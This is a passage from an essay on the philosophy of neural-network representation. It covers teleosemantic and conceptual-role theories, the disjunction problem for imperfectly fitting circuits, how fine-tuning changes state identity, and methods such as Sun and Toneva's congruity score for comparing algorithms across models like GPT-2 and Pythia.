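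Ruth Millikan gave more importance to the *consumer*, the part of a system that responds to a signal. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies this idea to monkeys' calls. A call's content is the circumstance in which the response of the monkeys that hear it would help them survive. If they climb a tree, for example, the call is about the kind of danger that climbing a tree protects them from.

This theory depends on the past, even though the consumer acts after the signal. The consumer gets its function from its history, so two systems with the same futures can still have states with different contents. In Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. The duplicate would respond to everything as the person would, so the two are in the same computational state. On the classical teleological theories,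 however, the duplicate's states have no content, because they have no history of selection or successful use. An artificial equivalent would be an untrained network whose random starting weights happened to match those of the trained cat classifier exactly.

Nicholas Shea's theory is less strict. Landau and Keren report that Shea thinks the new Swampman's states have no settled content but can acquire some as it learns from feedback. For Shea, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property and doing so helps explain how the system performs a task that learning or selection has stabilised. His account therefore uses the system's past, its present inputs and later effects.

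Conceptual role semantics is the closest of these theories to future-equivalence. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, describes it as the view that a representation's meaning is its role in perception, thought and decision-making. This role includes the effects the representation would have had if stimuli or other states had been different, just as future-equivalence covers inputs that nobody ever provides. The role also includes how the representation arises, which future-equivalence leaves out.

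Even a state's complete inner role may not fix what it refers to. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, imagines a teenager on Earth and an exact duplicate on a twin planet. Both think "Michael Jackson struts", but each is thinking of the singer on their own planet. If only one of the singers can strut, one thought is true and the other is false, although nothing differs inside the two heads. Block calls what the duplicates share *narrow* meaning, and the aspect that depends on which individuals they refer to *wide* meaning. A state's causes and effects inside a system could together fix its narrow meaning, but its wide meaning also depends on what is outside the system.

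The answer to Shai's question depends on which theory we choose. On teleological theories, a state can mean "cat" in the dark because of what it, or states like it, did in the past. On a conceptual role theory, it is enough that the state would play the right part in further thought and perception.

### A perfect fit leaves no mistakes

In the equality circuit, the variable B₂ records whether the objects in the second pair match. Suppose the objects are faces with ten possible expressions, so there are 100 ordered pairs, and a trained network gets every pair right except that it treats a smile and a grin as the same. We can describe the network's internal variable in two ways.

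| Second pair | Network treats the pair as | B₂: "the faces match" | B₂*: "they match, or are a smile and a grin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| two smiles | same | 1 | 1 |
| a smile and a frown | different | 0 | 0 |
| a smile and a grin | same | 0 | 1 |

The original variable fits 98 of the 100 pairs, and the altered one, B₂*, fits all 100. If the network's state represents whether the faces match, the network misrepresents a smile and a grin. If the state represents B₂*, the network makes no mistake. Geiger and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, such a network implements the altered algorithm, because only that one fits exactly. An algorithm that fits a network perfectly also fits its mistakes, so we can call something an error only if we prefer a description that fits less well. This is a new form of Fodor's disjunction problem, and future-equivalence doesn't avoid it, because if the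 network responds to a smile and a grin exactly as it does to two smiles, future-equivalence assigns both cases to the same state.

Geiger and colleagues suggest several reasons to prefer the less exact description. One is that a larger system may tend to correct the network's answer, which would make the original circuit an ideal that the network is moving towards. We could include this in a comparison of futures by counting the weights as part of the state and feedback as part of the input. But a network with frozen weights receives no correction, and in training someone has to choose the feedback. A trainer who wanted smiles and grins to count as the same would reward an answer that another trainer would penalise.

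We could look instead at what training rewarded. If the training labels treated smiles and grins as different, the variable's function was to track matching faces. Harding notes that tasks are easier to specify for artificial networks than for animals, because training optimises an explicit objective. This is harder for language models, which go through several stages of training with different objectives. Suppose a model completes a sentence with a popular myth. The state that produced the answer may have performed its function well if the model's task is to predict text, but it failed if the task is to answer truthfully. Harding also thinks it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt can give a state a new function.

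Simpler descriptions may also predict better on new objects, such as arrows. This is a good reason to prefer the original circuit if the network makes only one isolated mistake. But suppose it also confuses frowns with scowls and upright arrows with slightly tilted ones. "The objects are similar" would then predict new cases better than "the objects match", and all of these answers would be correct under that description. How the network generalises can show which rule it follows, but we need to know the task to say that it should have followed a different one.

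Once we have chosen a standard, we can test whether a misrepresentation caused a particular failure. In Harding's hypothetical example, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that they indicate a noun, while keeping other information the same. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, this supports the explanation. The researcher supplies the fact that "waltzes" is a noun here and uses the network's response to test whether the wrong state was responsible.

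### When later layers change

Future-equivalence defines a state by its effects, so changing a network's later layers can change the state without changing the activations. In the earlier network, two activations halve at each step and the output is x₁ + x₂. If further training changed only the output, to x₁ + 3x₂, the state would change but the activations would stay the same.

| Activations | Outputs before | Outputs after |
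|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4, 2, 1, … | 6, 3, 1.5, … |
| (1, 3) | 4, 2, 1, … | 10, 5, 2.5, … |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1, 0.5, … | 4, 2, 1, … |

The first two vectors used to be the same state and are now different states. If we match states across the two versions by their futures, the old (3, 1) corresponds to the new (1, 1), not to the new (3, 1).

In a language model, nearly any change to the later weights will alter some next-token probability. If two states count as the same only when all their futures match exactly, one step of fine-tuning could turn almost every state into a different one, and two separately trained models would almost never share a state. Philosophers call this kind of result *holism*. *Holism, Mental and Semantic* (Block, 1996) describes a strong version, in which a belief's identity depends on its relations to everything else the person believes. Critics object that no two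 people would then share a belief, which would leave psychologists with nothing to generalise about.

Block contrasts holism with *molecularism*, which ties meaning to a small part of the web that different people can share. "Bachelor", for example, might mean a man who has never married, whatever else someone believes about bachelors. Similarly, we can compare only some of a network's futures. If a state affects the choice between "is" and "are" in the same way before and after fine-tuning, we can count it as the same state for the purpose of verb agreement, even if its effects on other words have changed. Someone has to choose that purpose, as with any other readout.

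A theory based on causes can lead to a different conclusion. If fine-tuning doesn't change the early layers, the same inputs will still produce the same activations there, and those activations will carry the same information. Baker and colleagues describe how systems can reuse a representation for a new purpose. For instance, a brain area that may have evolved to represent faces and objects can come to represent written words.

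So when researchers report that two checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) share a feature, they might mean that the same inputs activate it or that it has the same effects. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. For example, after fine-tuning, the feature that responded to text about business but promoted words about war could still respond to business text but no longer promote those words.

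### Comparing different models

Separately trained models have different coordinates, so researchers often compare the geometry of their activations by checking whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. According to Landau and Keren, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) reports that this similarity grows as models get larger and better, even between text models and image models. It proposes that models converge because they all approximate the same underlying reality.

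Landau and Keren object that we can't infer what either model represents from the similarity of their geometries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that models can have similar geometries without being sensitive to the same property. Suppose that in a set of photographs every cat is indoors and every dog is outdoors. One model might sort the pictures by animal and another by background, yet both would put the same pictures close together. Some of the reported similarity may also be accidental. In a follow-up, Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that larger models offer more opportunities for spurious correlations. When they corrected for this, many of the effects disappeared, although some of the more local similarities remained.

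Baker and colleagues describe neural stitching, a test based on effects in which researchers feed one model's activations into the later layers of another. If the second model still performs well, its later layers can use the first model's states. If researchers train a translation between the two, they have to keep it simple, or it might do some of the computation itself, as flexible alignment maps can.

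In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two models use the same algorithm, without first working out what that algorithm is. In their terms, an interpretation is an algorithmic description of a model, and its implementations are all the models that fit the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

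To test this, they make variants of each model by changing components that don't affect how it performs the task. They then compare activations, counting two models as close if a linear map can turn the activations of each into those of the other. Let p₁ be how often two variants of the first model are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of the second model, and let p₂ be the same for the second model. The score, which they call congruity, is

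1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If the two models' variants are thoroughly mixed, p₁ and p₂ are both about 1/2 and the score is about 1. If each model's variants are always closer to one another than to the other model's, p₁ and p₂ are both 1 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested the score on algorithms they had written themselves. These were six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They built each procedure into a transformer and generated 100 variants of it. Pairs of models with the same procedure had high scores. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, but pairs that matched a sorting procedure with a counting one averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflected broader similarity between algorithms.

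Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits for this. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva could not establish why two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. He and colleagues found that different training runs of Pythia-160m relied on different numbers of attention heads. This is compatible with the high scores within a family, because several circuits can implement one interpretation.

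The formula's two parts can cancel out. Suppose the first model's variants form a tight cluster in the middle of a much wider spread of the second model's variants. The first model's variants could then always be closer to one another than to the second's, while the second's are always closer to the first's than to one another. Then p₁ would be 1 and p₂ would be 0, giving a perfect score of 1 even though the two sets of variants are quite different. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would be safer.

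Sun and Toneva also prove limits on what activations can reveal. Leaving out several error terms, their upper bound is

distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between activations,

where κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ among themselves. If an interpretation is very detailed, its implementations are all alike, κ is small and similar activations are good evidence of a shared algorithm. If it specifies only which outputs go with which inputs, very different circuits can implement it, and similar activations tell us little. The verdict on whether two models work in the same way therefore depends on the grain of the description.

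One use they propose is to study a small model and apply the results to a larger one. On this task, they found Pythia-160M equivalent to Pythia-2.8B, which has more than 17 times as many parameters. This is reasonable evidence that the two models choose the name in the same way. But a researcher who had found a state representing the giver in the small model would still have to find its counterpart in the large one and test what produces it and what it does there.
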